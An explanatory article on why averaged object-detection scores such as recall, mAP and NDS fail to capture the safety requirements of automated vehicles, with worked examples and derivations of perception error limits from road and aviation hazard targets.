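# Mismatch between machine learning performance metrics and system safety requirements

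## What detection scores measure and what safety requirements ask

Automated vehicles and some aircraft systems rely on machine-learned perception, in which neural networks turn camera images or laser scans into a list of nearby objects. Researchers usually judge these networks by averaged scores, such as the share of objects a network finds across a test set. Safety engineers start with how often the whole vehicle may cause harm and how bad that harm would be, so a network can have a high average score and still fail to meet the safety requirements.

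Suppose a car is driving at 30 km/h among twenty other vehicles, about the average number in one labelled moment of the driving dataset that Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues describe in *nuScenes* (2019). One detector misses only a car parked 50 m away in the next lane, and another misses only a car standing 10 m ahead in the same lane. Both find nineteen of the twenty vehicles, so both have 95% recall. The first error probably doesn't affect the drive. In the second case, the car will reach the obstacle in 1.2 seconds unless it brakes. Hard braking from 30 km/h takes a little over 4 m, so the car can still stop in time if it starts braking within about 0.7 seconds, but nothing in the detector's output gives a reason to brake.

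### From sensor to brakes

The detector is one of several components that run in sequence. Sensors (cameras, radar, and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses) produce a frame, which is one image or scan. The detector turns the frame into a list of boxes, each with a class, a position and a confidence. A tracker joins the boxes from successive frames into tracks, one per object, and estimates how each object is moving. The planner uses those tracks to choose the vehicle's path and speed, and a controller carries them out by steering and braking. Real systems have more parts. The typical architecture in the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) has eight separate vision components in the perception stage alone. But the planner still depends on the detector's output. Deniz and Koçyiğit (2026) point out in *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection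 with promptable segmentation* that the planner will not brake for a pedestrian the detector left out.

A detection error may also have no effect on what the system does. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, describes an aircraft system that detects "No Entry" signs during taxiing and warns the crew. The detector examines one image at a time, and a later stage confirms a sign once enough of twelve successive results are detections, so the crew may still be warned if the detector misses the sign in a single image. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, give an example in which even a lasting error does no damage. A network mistakes an unfamiliar sign that requires stopping for a different sign that also requires stopping, so the car still stops. Safety-relevant errors are the narrower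 set that can change what the vehicle does in a way that can cause harm.

### How the scores work

A detector's box almost never coincides exactly with the true box, so every score needs a rule for when the two match. The older rule uses intersection over union (IoU), the area or volume the two boxes share divided by the total they cover. KITTI, an earlier driving benchmark, requires an IoU of 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians. If a predicted box is 60 cm too far forward but otherwise exact, the IoU is still 0.76 for a 4.5 m car but zero for a pedestrian whose box is 60 cm deep, although the detector has plainly found the pedestrian.

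For that reason nuScenes matches by the distance between box centres on the ground. When Caesar and colleagues compared the two rules, overlap matching gave small objects such as pedestrians and bicycles scores of zero, so detectors could not be ranked on them. With a 2 m centre distance, a camera-only detector scored higher than both lidar detectors on bicycles.

A real object with no matching detection is a miss (false negative), and a detection with no matching real object is a false alarm (false positive). Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its detections that match a real object. Both depend on the confidence threshold, the level below which the system discards a detection. Lowering the threshold generally reduces misses but increases false alarms.

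Average precision (AP) avoids the choice of a threshold by running through all of them. One sorts the detections by confidence, walks down the list, notes precision and recall at each step, and takes the area under the resulting curve. Suppose a scene holds four real cars and the detector returns five boxes:

| Rank | Confidence | Real car? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
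| 1 | 0.95 | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.90 | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.80 | no | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.60 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.40 | no | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Recall rises three times, by a quarter each time, at precisions of 1, 1 and 0.75. The area is 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69. (nuScenes leaves out the part of the curve where recall or precision is under 10%, so its figure would differ a little.) The fourth car never appears on the list, so the last quarter of the recall axis adds nothing to the area, regardless of where that car was standing.

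Mean average precision (mAP) is AP averaged over the object classes. nuScenes has ten classes and also averages over four matching distances (0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m), so its mAP is the mean of forty APs. nuScenes scores vehicles out to 50 m and pedestrians out to 40 m, and within those limits a distant car counts as much as a nearby one.

The vehicle still needs a single confidence threshold, and mAP is a poor guide to choosing it. Deniz and Koçyiğit built a detector on top of a general-purpose image segmentation model and lowered its threshold from 0.5 to 0.2. This raised the number of boxes from 143,012 to 277,291 on test data with roughly 122,000 objects to find. More than half of the boxes at the lower threshold therefore correspond to nothing that the benchmark scores, and a planner that treated every box as a real object would struggle. The mAP still rose by 0.031, because extra detections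 at the bottom of the ranking can add area under the precision-recall curve but cannot remove any.

The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) adds the quality of the boxes. For every matched object it measures five errors: position in metres, size, heading in radians, speed in metres per second, and attributes (whether a pedestrian is sitting or standing, for instance). After averaging each error over the classes, it combines them with mAP:

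NDS = [5 × mAP + sum over the five errors of (1 − min(1, error))] / 10

Half of the nuScenes detection score (NDS) is mAP, and the other half reflects how accurately the detector measures the objects it finds. In the original nuScenes comparison, PointPillars, which uses lidar, and MonoDIS, which uses one camera image at a time, had almost the same mAP, 30.5% and 30.4%. Their NDS was 45.3% and 38.4%, mostly because MonoDIS had larger errors in position (74 cm against 52 cm) and speed (1.55 m/s against 0.32 m/s). A planner needs accurate speed estimates, so in this respect NDS is closer than mAP to what driving requires. But the formula caps every error at 1, so the 1.55 m/s error lowered MonoDIS's score by the same amount as a 10 m/s error would have. Cars that the detector misses don't count toward the speed error. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023)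 also notes that NDS, like mAP, ignores how far an object is from the vehicle.

### What a safety requirement asks

Safety engineering begins with the vehicle and works down to the parts. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), a standard for driving functions that depend on sensing their surroundings, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm that arises from the vehicle's behaviour. Driving on towards a stopped car is a hazard, and so is braking hard on a motorway for no reason. A missed detection may cause a hazard but is not itself one. The standard defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

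A second standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), better known as ISO 26262, classifies hazards by severity, exposure and controllability. Severity is how badly people could get hurt, and exposure is how likely the vehicle is to be in a situation where the hazard matters. Controllability is whether the people involved can still prevent an accident. For example, an attentive driver may brake for a car that the detector missed, but a vehicle with no driver lacks that safeguard. Abrecht and colleagues compare this classification with the usual practice in machine learning, where each training example contributes equally to the error that the network learns to reduce. In safety work, a rare event with grave consequences can matter as much as a frequent, mild one.

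The risk assessment produces a safety target, which is the highest tolerable rate or probability of a hazard or of harm. ISO gives the example of one accident per a certain number of kilometres, which engineers would derive from traffic statistics. In civil aviation, where a hazard is called a failure condition, the limits are fixed. According to Pai, a "minor" condition, such as a slight loss of safety margin or a little more work for the crew, may have a probability of at most one in a thousand per flight hour, and more severe conditions have stricter limits. Engineers then divide the target among the parts of the system. The share they assign to one component's errors is that component's error budget.

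Recall is a share of the objects in a test set, while a safety target is a rate per hour, per flight or per kilometre, so the two can't be compared directly. They can be roughly converted. With twenty vehicles in view and a recall of 95%, a detector misses one vehicle per frame on average. At the two labelled frames per second in nuScenes, that makes 7,200 misses an hour. Even aviation's limit for minor failure conditions is about seven million times smaller. If a car with such a detector is safe, nearly all of those misses must be harmless, or something later in the chain must make up for them. Checking this requires information that recall doesn't include, such as how often the car meets an object it must react to, how long each miss lasts and what the planner does in the meantime.

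### Broken parts, and working parts that fall short

ISO 26262 covers functional safety, meaning hazards caused by malfunctions. In its guidance's airbag example, the hazard is an airbag that fires when it should not, and the safety goal is that it fires only in a crash that requires it. The design can use two independent accelerometers and two firing circuits, with the airbag inflating only if both circuits close. The guidance explicitly excludes nominal performance, which is how well a system does its job when nothing is wrong with it.

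The missed car at 10 m falls into that gap. The camera and processor may be working correctly, and the code may contain no bug. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448:2022) covers such cases, where the hazard comes from an insufficient specification or insufficient performance. In one of its examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes. The circumstances that lead to the mistake are the triggering condition, and the system's limited ability to tell signs from cars is the performance insufficiency. According to the standard, such problems matter particularly in machine learning.

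The two standards overlap more than their titles suggest. ISO acknowledges that an insufficiency could be called a systematic fault, a mistake built in at the design stage, but separates the two because their remedies differ. That seems right for learned detectors. Engineers applying ISO 26262 assume that the intended function is safe and look for departures from it. A network that misses one car in twenty is doing what its training produced, so there is no departure to find. ISO lists ISO 21448 as up for revision, and it took comments on a working draft of the next ISO 26262 vocabulary until 3 March 2026.

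### Why software carries no failure probability

Hardware breaks at random, so engineers can give it a failure rate. Software does not wear out, and ISO treats all software faults as systematic, meaning that they result from mistakes in design or specification. It sets probabilistic targets only for random hardware failures. For software, the standard requires more rigorous development as the risk grows, on a scale from A to D called the Automotive Safety Integrity Level. Civil aviation has a similar scale of development assurance levels, and Pai notes that the omission of failure probabilities from its software guidelines is deliberate. This approach makes sense because an engineer who knows about a bug should fix it rather than estimate its probability.

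But the practice depends on a written specification to check the code against, and on mistakes that people can find and remove. For a learned component, the National Academies observe, training examples take the place of the specification, and they are always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input. A team can follow its process correctly and still produce a network that is wrong on some share of its inputs. More rigour may shrink that share but does not justify treating it as zero, which is roughly how conventional assurance treats the bugs that remain in well-made software.

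It would be a mistake to conclude that the network behaves randomly. Once training has stopped, Pai points out, the same input always produces the same output, so its errors are as systematic as any bug. The element of chance lies in which inputs turn up. Pai therefore defines the network's probability of failure as the combined probability of all the inputs on which it is wrong:

Pr(failure) = sum over all inputs x of [1 if the output for x is wrong, 0 if it is right] × Pr(x)

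This gives a safety assessment a number to work with, but the number depends on both the network and its surroundings. Given equally heavy traffic by day and night, a detector that misses 1% of cars by day and 10% by night would miss 2.0% overall if 11.6% of frames were taken at night, as in nuScenes. In a fleet that does half its driving at night, the same detector would miss 5.5%. The formula also counts every wrong output as a failure, whether or not it could hurt anyone, so Pai's method concentrates on requirements whose violation would contribute to a failure condition.

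The National Academies conclude that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because the statistical assumptions behind them discount rare events. They want verified accuracy across all the conditions in which a system may operate, with much lower error rates where the harm would be worse. Mathematical arguments and derivations from hazard targets help establish how far present detectors are from this standard by showing what a score leaves out and how many errors a target permits. Recorded driving, simulation, training experiments and measurements of confidence show how actual detectors behave under selected conditions. Crashes and recalls of deployed vehicles provide evidence from actual road use, but it is harder to separate the detector's contribution from other causes.

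## Why averaged scores count harmful and harmless errors alike

An averaged score gives every error the same weight, while a safety assessment weights each error by the harm it may cause. Their formulas look similar, but the score lacks two factors that the safety assessment includes.

### Average loss and risk

Machine learning researchers measure errors with a loss function, which compares a prediction with the truth and returns a number. For detection, the simplest choice is 1 for a missed object and 0 for a detected one. A test score averages the loss over the n objects in the test set:

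average loss = (1/n) × sum over the n objects of loss(prediction, truth)

With this choice of loss, the average is the share of missed objects, or one minus recall. Risk is a sum over the situations a vehicle may meet:

risk = sum over situations of exposure × P(error) × P(harm if there is an error) × severity

The stopped car 10 m ahead and the parked car 50 m away are two such situations. An empty road is another, because the detector may report a car that isn't there.

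Abrecht and colleagues note that the data can capture exposure, through how often each situation appears, but that engineers have to add severity themselves. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, trace the gap to the loss function, which takes only the prediction and the true label as inputs, while the harm an error causes may also depend on the scene. Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, call this omission "input myopia". In one of their examples, a vision model fails to recognise a pedestrian, who may be on the pavement or crossing the road.

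Call the last two factors of the risk formula, multiplied together, the danger of an error. If the test set contains each situation as often as real driving does, the formula for the mean of a product gives:

risk = average error rate × average danger + covariance of error rate and danger

For a given vehicle and planner, the average danger is the same whichever detector is installed. The covariance between error and danger is positive if a detector errs mostly where errors are dangerous, and negative if it errs mostly where they are harmless. Ranking two detectors by average error rate therefore gives the same order as ranking them by risk if all errors are equally dangerous, which makes the covariance zero, or if the covariances differ too little to reverse the order. Both conditions assume realistic test data, but Caesar and colleagues hand-picked the 1,000 nuScenes scenes because they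 were interesting.

A stricter condition works for any mix of situations and dangers: one detector errs no more often than the other in every situation. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, reach a similar condition for the trade-off between misses and false alarms. They compute the expected cost of a classifier that sorts cases into positives and negatives:

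expected cost = share of positives × miss rate × cost of a miss + share of negatives × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm

In one of their scenarios, negatives outnumber positives five to one. Suppose one classifier misses 40% of positives and raises a false alarm on 2% of negatives, while another misses 10% and raises a false alarm on 15%. If each error of either kind counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss per case is 0.08 for the first classifier and 0.14 for the second, so the first is better. If a miss counts as 25 and a false alarm still counts as 1, the expected losses are 1.68 and 0.54, so the second is better.

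### Two detectors with the same score

Two hypothetical detectors are tested on 100 objects of one class, 10 of which are close and in the vehicle's path. Detector A misses 10 harmless objects, and detector B misses the 10 in the path. Both have a recall of 0.90. Neither raises false alarms, so precision stays at 1 throughout the ranked list of detections. The area under each precision-recall curve is therefore a rectangle 1 high and 0.90 wide, which gives both detectors an average precision (AP) of 0.90.

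Suppose a missed object in the path leads to harm half the time, a missed object elsewhere leads to harm once in 10,000 times, and the harm is equally severe in both cases. Detector C, added for comparison, misses one object in the path and five elsewhere.

| Detector | Missed in the path (of 10) | Missed elsewhere (of 90) | Recall and AP | Expected number of harmful outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
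| A | 0 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 0.90 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 5 | 0.94 | 0.5 |

A and B have the same score, but B is 5,000 times as risky as A. C would rank first on a benchmark, even though it is about 500 times as risky as A.

Real detectors probably resemble A more than B. *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) points out that a distant object covers fewer camera pixels and returns fewer laser points, so sensors do worse far away, where a miss usually matters less. An averaged score can then make a detector look less safe than it is. But distance is only one influence, since someone stepping out from behind a parked van is both close and hard to see.

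### The weights inside mAP

Averaging over classes also assigns weights that were not chosen for safety. With K classes, each class has a weight of 1/K. If there are no false alarms, each additional miss in a class of n objects lowers mAP by 1/(K × n), so objects in smaller classes count for more. Within a class, a parked car counts as much as one approaching at speed. *EPSM* (2025), which proposes a safety-based score, lists ignoring speed among the shortcomings of precision, recall, AP and mAP.

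The nuScenes mAP weights ten classes equally, so traffic cones and barriers together make up 20% of it, twice the share of pedestrians. The lidar detector PointPillars and the camera detector MonoDIS nearly tie at about 30% mAP, but which is better depends on the weights. According to Caesar and colleagues, PointPillars had an AP of 59.7% for pedestrians against 37.0% for MonoDIS, while MonoDIS led on cones by 48.7% to 30.8%. Without cones and barriers, PointPillars would average 29.4% and MonoDIS 25.5%. For pedestrians, bicycles and motorcycles alone, MonoDIS would lead by 30.2% to 29.4%, because PointPillars found almost no bicycles.

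A detector could miss every instance of some kinds of object without lowering its mAP. Caesar and colleagues labelled 23 kinds of object, then merged similar ones and dropped those with fewer than 10,000 labels, which left ten classes. They merged children into the pedestrian class but left out wheelchairs, strollers, animals and debris.

### What else AP leaves out

Average precision (AP) summarises a whole precision-recall curve, while a vehicle's detector operates at one point on it. In *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)*, Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2018) constructed three very different detectors with the same AP of 0.5. One finds half the objects and raises no false alarms, another finds every object but reports each of them twice, and the third is in between. For a planner, detecting a car twice is likely to be a smaller problem than missing it.

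AP also depends only on the order of the confidence values. If a software update halved them all, AP would not change, but a vehicle with a fixed threshold of 0.5 would discard every detection. Hutchinson and colleagues therefore recommend reporting pairs of precision and recall. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), however, defend evaluation across many thresholds in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*. They favour measures such as the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Unlike AP, the Brier score would change if the confidences were halved.

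The usual matching rules also do not depend on the direction of a position error. If a detector places a 4.5 m car half a metre too near or too far, the IoU is 0.8 and the centre distance is 0.5 m in both cases. The first error may cause the vehicle to brake early, and the second may cause it to brake late.

Deng, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective*, tested whether IoU reflects such differences. They enlarged the recording vehicle's outline by 80% and counted any object overlapping it as a collision, though none of these were real crashes. They ran a lidar detector on the Waymo Open Dataset, a collection of recorded drives. The mean IoU was 0.903 where the detector's boxes and the true shapes both indicated a collision, and 0.904 where only one of them did. So a box can overlap the true one well and still wrongly indicate whether the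 way is clear. Deng and colleagues propose measuring the error in the distance from the vehicle's path to the object's edge. The error's sign shows whether the box sticks out too far or leaves part of the object uncovered, though by default they drop the sign.

### Errors that cluster in a few images

AP pools all the detections in a test set, so a hundred false alarms in one image can affect the score as much as one false alarm in each of a hundred images. For a vehicle, the first case is a severe failure at a single moment, while the second may be a hundred brief disturbances or one that persists. *Optimal Correction Cost for Object Detection Evaluation* (Otani, 2022) instead scores each image by the cost of correcting its detections, and this measure agreed better with human preferences than mAP did.

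In *Hardware faults that matter*, Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022) studied the problem using bit flips, which are changes to a single bit in a computer's memory, caused for example by radiation. They generated 100 artificial objects, each with a 70% chance of detection, and added 0.3 false alarms per correct detection. All detections had random confidences between 0.7 and 1. They then added more false alarms or deleted correct detections, as a fault might. Even large numbers of low-confidence false alarms barely changed average precision (AP), but a few high-confidence ones lowered it considerably.

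The same thing happens with detector A. A thousand false alarms ranked below its 90 correct detections leave AP at 0.90, but ten ranked above them reduce it to 0.67. Many benchmarks smooth the curve, which would give 0.81 instead of 0.67. Qutub and colleagues object that a false alarm can be dangerous whatever its confidence, but it can be dangerous only if its confidence passes the vehicle's threshold, and AP doesn't take that threshold into account.

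They then flipped one bit per image in real detectors. In YOLOv3, tested on the KITTI driving images, faults in the network's weights lowered AP from 89.4% to 34.4%. But in one example with the same detector and dataset, only 3.2% of 1,000 images had altered detections. Faults tended to produce many confident false alarms in those few images, and averaging over classes made the drop larger because rare classes were especially vulnerable. In Faster R-CNN, by contrast, faults in intermediate calculations changed AP on KITTI by less than 0.1 percentage points, although 0.7% of images lost more than 30% of their correct detections.

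Qutub and colleagues conclude that AP exaggerated the danger of faults for YOLOv3 and hid it for Faster R-CNN. This conclusion is convincing for Faster R-CNN but less so for YOLOv3. When a weight fault did alter YOLOv3's detections on KITTI, it added 59 false alarms on average, and the false boxes covered 81% of the image. Whether such an image is dangerous depends on what the tracker and planner do with it. The share of altered images doesn't measure risk either, since it includes images where a fault corrected an error, and Qutub and colleagues advise reporting severity alongside it. All these percentages assume a fault in every image, so they are not failure rates for normal driving.

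### Letting a classifier answer "I don't know"

Precision and recall come from information retrieval, where the aim is to find relevant documents. Gharib and Bondavalli, in *On the Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning Algorithms for Safety-critical Systems*, argue that such measures focus on correct answers and give too little weight to wrong ones. This criticism applies less to recall, which is one minus the share of misses. They argue more convincingly that misses and false alarms have different consequences. A pedestrian the system misses may die, while a false alarm may be anything from insignificant to catastrophic.

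Moving a single threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so one proposal uses two thresholds. The classifier reports a pedestrian when the score is above the upper threshold and no pedestrian when it is below the lower one. In between, it gives no prediction, and the system must not base a safety-critical decision on the classifier's output. Engineers would set the thresholds so that the remaining wrong answers stay within the tolerable hazard rate. The proposed measures include the share of pedestrians that the classifier confirms and the share of all cases in which it gives no prediction.

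This is a position paper without experiments, and the new measures still count all pedestrians equally. A classifier that outputs "I don't know" for 10 of 100 pedestrians confirms 90% of them, whether those 10 are far away or directly in front of the car. If they are in front, the vehicle still has to respond, and continuing at the same speed would be as dangerous as if the classifier had missed them.

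### The case for averaged scores

Averaged scores are easy to compute because they require only labelled data and the detector's output, and they make detectors comparable across research groups. Deng and colleagues accept that mAP is a good proxy for performance in general scene understanding, and warn that scores based on a planner may change with the planner. Average accuracy is much better suited to evaluating a learning method than to deciding whether to use a model in an application, a distinction Hutchinson and colleagues draw.

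An average nuScenes frame contains 20 vehicles and 7 pedestrians, so vehicles would dominate a score that pooled all objects. Equal class weights prevent this, and they don't depend on anyone's guesses about harm. Weighting by danger would require estimating the harm of each outcome, and Varshney and Alemzadeh consider it nearly impossible even to list all the outcomes for a system such as a self-driving car.

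AP is fairly hard to game, with one known exception. In *Evaluating Large-Vocabulary Object Detectors*, Dave, Dollár and colleagues (2021) studied LVIS, an image benchmark with 1,203 classes that accepts at most 300 detections per image. They discarded some confident detections of common objects to make room for doubtful detections of rare ones, which raised AP from 22.6 to 23.8 without improving the detector. The trick depends on the limit on detections. On COCO, which has 80 classes, raising the limit from 100 to 10,000 changed AP by only 0.1 points, so the trick would probably have little effect on a benchmark with ten classes.

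Finally, Piazzoni and colleagues regard a perfect score as the right goal, since perception would then match the truth. On nuScenes this would hold only for the test data and the ten classes, and even a perfect mAP allows position errors of almost half a metre. Short of perfection, a high recall does limit how many dangerous misses there can be. If a share f of the objects is in the vehicle's path, then

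recall in the path ≥ 1 − (1 − overall recall) / f

A detector with an overall recall of 99% misses 1% of all objects. If 10% of objects are in the path, it must find at least 90% of those, but if only 1% are in the path, it could miss every one. Real detectors may not come near this worst case, and simulations can test how closely mAP correlates with collisions in practice.

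## Deriving perception error limits from road-vehicle hazards

To set a requirement for a detector, engineers start from a tolerable rate of harm, estimate how often an error would lead to harm, and calculate the highest error rate the detector may have.

### From harm to hazardous behaviour

ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction, illustrates the first step in an annex. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, analyse the annex's formula, which in words is:

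tolerable rate of harm = rate of hazardous behaviour × P(exposure) × P(loss of control) × P(severe harm)

Hazardous behaviour is something the vehicle does, or fails to do, that can create a hazard, such as braking hard when there is no need. Suppose needless hard braking may cause at most one severe injury per million hours. Another car is following closely in 10% of cases, its driver fails to avoid a collision in 20% of those, and half of the collisions cause severe injury. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives one severe injury per 100 needless brakings, so the vehicle may brake hard needlessly at most once every 10,000 hours.

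Putze and colleagues find three faults in this formula. The first is that each probability depends only on the step just before it, when it should depend on everything earlier in the chain. For example, how badly a rear-end collision injures people depends on whether it happens on a motorway or in a car park, but the formula doesn't account for the location once control is lost.

The second fault is that the formula covers one hazardous behaviour in one kind of scenario, although several may lead to the same harm. In an example from Putze and colleagues, sheets of ice lie on the roof of a truck. An automated car behind it may fail to notice the ice and follow too closely, or it may see the ice fall and swerve badly. Either way the ice may hit the car and injure the people inside. If engineers gave each path the whole tolerable rate, the total could be twice the target, and with twenty paths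 it could be twenty times the target. Putze and colleagues therefore add up the paths:

P(harm) ≤ sum over all paths of P(T) × P(B given T) × P(E given B and T) × P(harm given E, B and T)

T is the triggering condition (ice on the truck), B is the hazardous behaviour (following too closely), and E is the hazardous event (the ice starts to fall while the car is too close). The sum is an upper limit because paths may overlap. This limit holds only if engineers have identified every path, which is a strong assumption on public roads.

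Third, the annex takes its probabilities from field data, as if they were the same for every vehicle. A car that uses motorways more often will spend more time behind trucks, so its exposure to falling ice depends partly on its route planning.

### From severe collisions to missed vehicles

The annex stops at the vehicle's behaviour. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, continue down to perception. (MTBF is the mean time between failures, which here are collisions.) Their model rests on the idea that a perception error causes a collision only if it coincides with a dangerous traffic situation:

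collision rate = perception error rate × probability of a dangerous situation

The full model sums this product over misses and false alarms, and over different speeds and road types. It counts only safety-relevant errors. When one car follows another, a distance error is safety-relevant if the real gap is shorter than the minimum safe distance but the perceived gap is longer. Oboril and colleagues treat a missed car as one perceived at infinite distance.

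They apply the model to German motorways, where 19,980 accidents with severe or fatal injuries occurred over 252.8 billion km in 2019. At an average of 100 km/h, that is about one such accident per 130,000 hours. A target of one severe collision per million hours would make an automated vehicle about eight times as safe as the 2019 average.

Oboril and colleagues take the probability of a dangerous situation from HighD, 150 hours of drone recordings of motorway traffic. They count a situation as dangerous if the car ahead is braking, or if the following car is faster and could reach it within five seconds. They leave out false alarms. At 130 km/h, a false alarm that caused one second of emergency braking would lead to a severe collision only if the car behind were less than 20 m away.

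| Speed (km/h) | Share of driving time | Share of that time in a dangerous situation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 | 0.234 | 0.308 | 0.072 |
| 100–130 | 0.640 | 0.176 | 0.113 |
| 130–180 | 0.126 | 0.115 | 0.014 |
| Total | 1.000 | | 0.199 |

Dividing the target by this total gives the limit on misses:

1 per million hours / 0.199 = 5 per million hours

So the detector may have one safety-relevant miss every 200,000 hours. (The paper's text gives the total as 0.176, which is the value for the middle speed range alone, but its error limits match 0.199.)

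For comparison, Oboril and colleagues tested the lidar detector PointPillars on 1.4 hours of recordings from the Lyft dataset. They assumed the worst case, in which every missed car was standing still and the automated vehicle was driving at the speed limit. In 17 frames, or about 12 per hour, the detector missed a vehicle in a way that could cause a severe collision. (The paper prints "errors/second", but its arithmetic gives errors per hour.) Multiplied by 0.199, that rate would mean a severe collision about every 25 minutes.

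The 17 frames belonged to three events. Events are probably a better count than frames, because a car that the detector misses in six consecutive frames can be hit only once, though very brief misses may do no harm. Three events in 1.4 hours is about two per hour, still more than 400,000 times the limit. With so few events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 6 per hour, but even the low end is far above the limit. The detector was an academic one with a recall of about 90%, and Oboril and colleagues expect a real vehicle with several kinds of sensor to do much better. The result is more useful as a measure of how strict the limit is than as a forecast for any vehicle.

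### Several chances to brake

A vehicle approaching an obstacle has many frames in which to detect it. In *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020) work out what this implies for a deliberately simple case. A car drives at constant speed along a straight, single-lane road where stationary obstacles sometimes appear. The car brakes as soon as its estimate of the distance to the nearest obstacle falls below a threshold.

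Suppose the car brakes when it estimates that an obstacle is less than 20 m away, and it needs 10 m to stop. At 10 m/s, with ten distance estimates per second, it gets ten estimates while it still has room to stop, and it hits the obstacle only if all ten are above 20 m. If each estimate has a 10% chance of being that wrong and the errors are independent, the chance of a collision is one in ten billion. But successive frames look much alike, so one bad estimate makes another more likely. In the worst case, one wrong estimate means all ten are wrong, and the chance of a collision is one in ten.

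Vaicenavicius and colleagues use the worst case to argue that a system is safe, because it requires no assumption about how the errors are related:

expected collisions ≤ expected obstacles × lowest probability of a too-long estimate at any point in the window

In Vaicenavicius and colleagues' example, the target is less than one collision per 100,000 km. If road statistics show fewer than one obstacle per 100 km, the probability of a too-long estimate only has to be below 0.001 at one point in the window. Engineers can measure the obstacle rate and the error probability separately, and reuse the obstacle rate when they change the detector. To argue that a system is unsafe, Vaicenavicius and colleagues assume that errors are independent, which is about the most favourable case to expect. A system that misses the target even under this assumption is very likely to be unsafe.

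The example treats false alarms as harmless, so a car that constantly braked for no reason would pass. Vaicenavicius and colleagues acknowledge that on a real road such braking could cause a crash with a vehicle behind.

### Counting only hazardous patterns of misses

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) extends the approach into a template for a safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. The template starts with a limit on the probability of a crash caused by perception and treats it as a risk budget, which engineers divide among hazardous misperception patterns. Each pattern pairs a driving situation with the sequences of errors that would cause a crash in it. Engineers also reserve a share of the budget for crashes that no pattern covers. The paper suggests basing the patterns on a US list of pre-crash scenarios that accounts for 99.4%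 of reported light-vehicle crashes, which would leave 0.6% for the reserve.

For each pattern, the template multiplies three probabilities:

P(crash from this pattern) = P(situation) × P(error sequence in that situation) × P(crash given both)

Salay and colleagues worked through the example of a stopped car ahead, with PointPillars as the detector. The approaching vehicle drives at up to 40 km/h and processes ten frames per second. They used physics and simulation to find that, at the worst moment, an interruption in braking becomes dangerous after 0.48 seconds, or five frames. The tracker drops an object only after the detector has missed it in nine consecutive frames. A crash therefore requires at least 14 missed frames out of the 55 or fewer in the approach.

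They then measured how often PointPillars missed the car directly ahead in recordings from the KITTI dataset. Errors on other objects did not count. Crowded scenes, with more than ten objects within 40 m, got a separate estimate:

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Car ahead missed | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit after allowing for sample size | 6.7% | 11.0% |
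| Limit on the probability of 14 or more misses in 55 frames | 0.0000115 | 0.00206 |

Weighting the figures in the last row by how common each kind of scene is gives about one dangerous sequence in 10,000 approaches. Crowded scenes contribute 89% of that, although the detector missed a slightly smaller share of cars in them than in the other scenes. They contribute so much because 67 frames are too few to rule out a much higher miss rate. It would make sense to collect more crowded scenes before improving the detector.

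Salay and colleagues assume a stopped car at every intersection and an intersection every 500 m, which makes 80 approaches per hour at 40 km/h. They also assume that every sequence with 14 misses ends in a crash. This gives at most 2.2 crashes per ten million frames, or one per 125 hours of driving. These assumptions are pessimistic, so the true rate may be far lower. But the limit covers only one pattern, and it is about 8,000 times the target of one collision per million hours that Oboril and colleagues use.

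The measure this method produces is still a share of test frames, so it is as easy to compute as recall. It differs from recall in which frames and objects it counts, and engineers can trace its limit back to a crash rate.

### What the standards leave to the developer

Many requirements for detectors start from something other than a crash rate. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) derives them from the rule that the vehicle shall stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. The detector must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing from 50 m away, miss them in no more than one frame in five, and place them within 50 cm of their true position.

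The 50 m is the distance a car needs to stop comfortably from 60 km/h. At the braking rate that Gauerhof and colleagues assume, braking takes 25 m, which leaves about 1.5 seconds to react. The other two figures are engineering judgements. One relies on the next component ignoring changes that last a single frame, and the other, 50 cm, seemed a sufficient margin. These reasons are sensible, but they don't show how many pedestrians a vehicle that met all three requirements would hit.

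ISO 21448 permits this approach. Putze and colleagues point out that its clauses on risk evaluation and validation do not require developers to quantify risk, although most of its example acceptance criteria are quantitative. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, note that the standard requires test data to approximate the real world well but gives no practical guidance on collecting such data.

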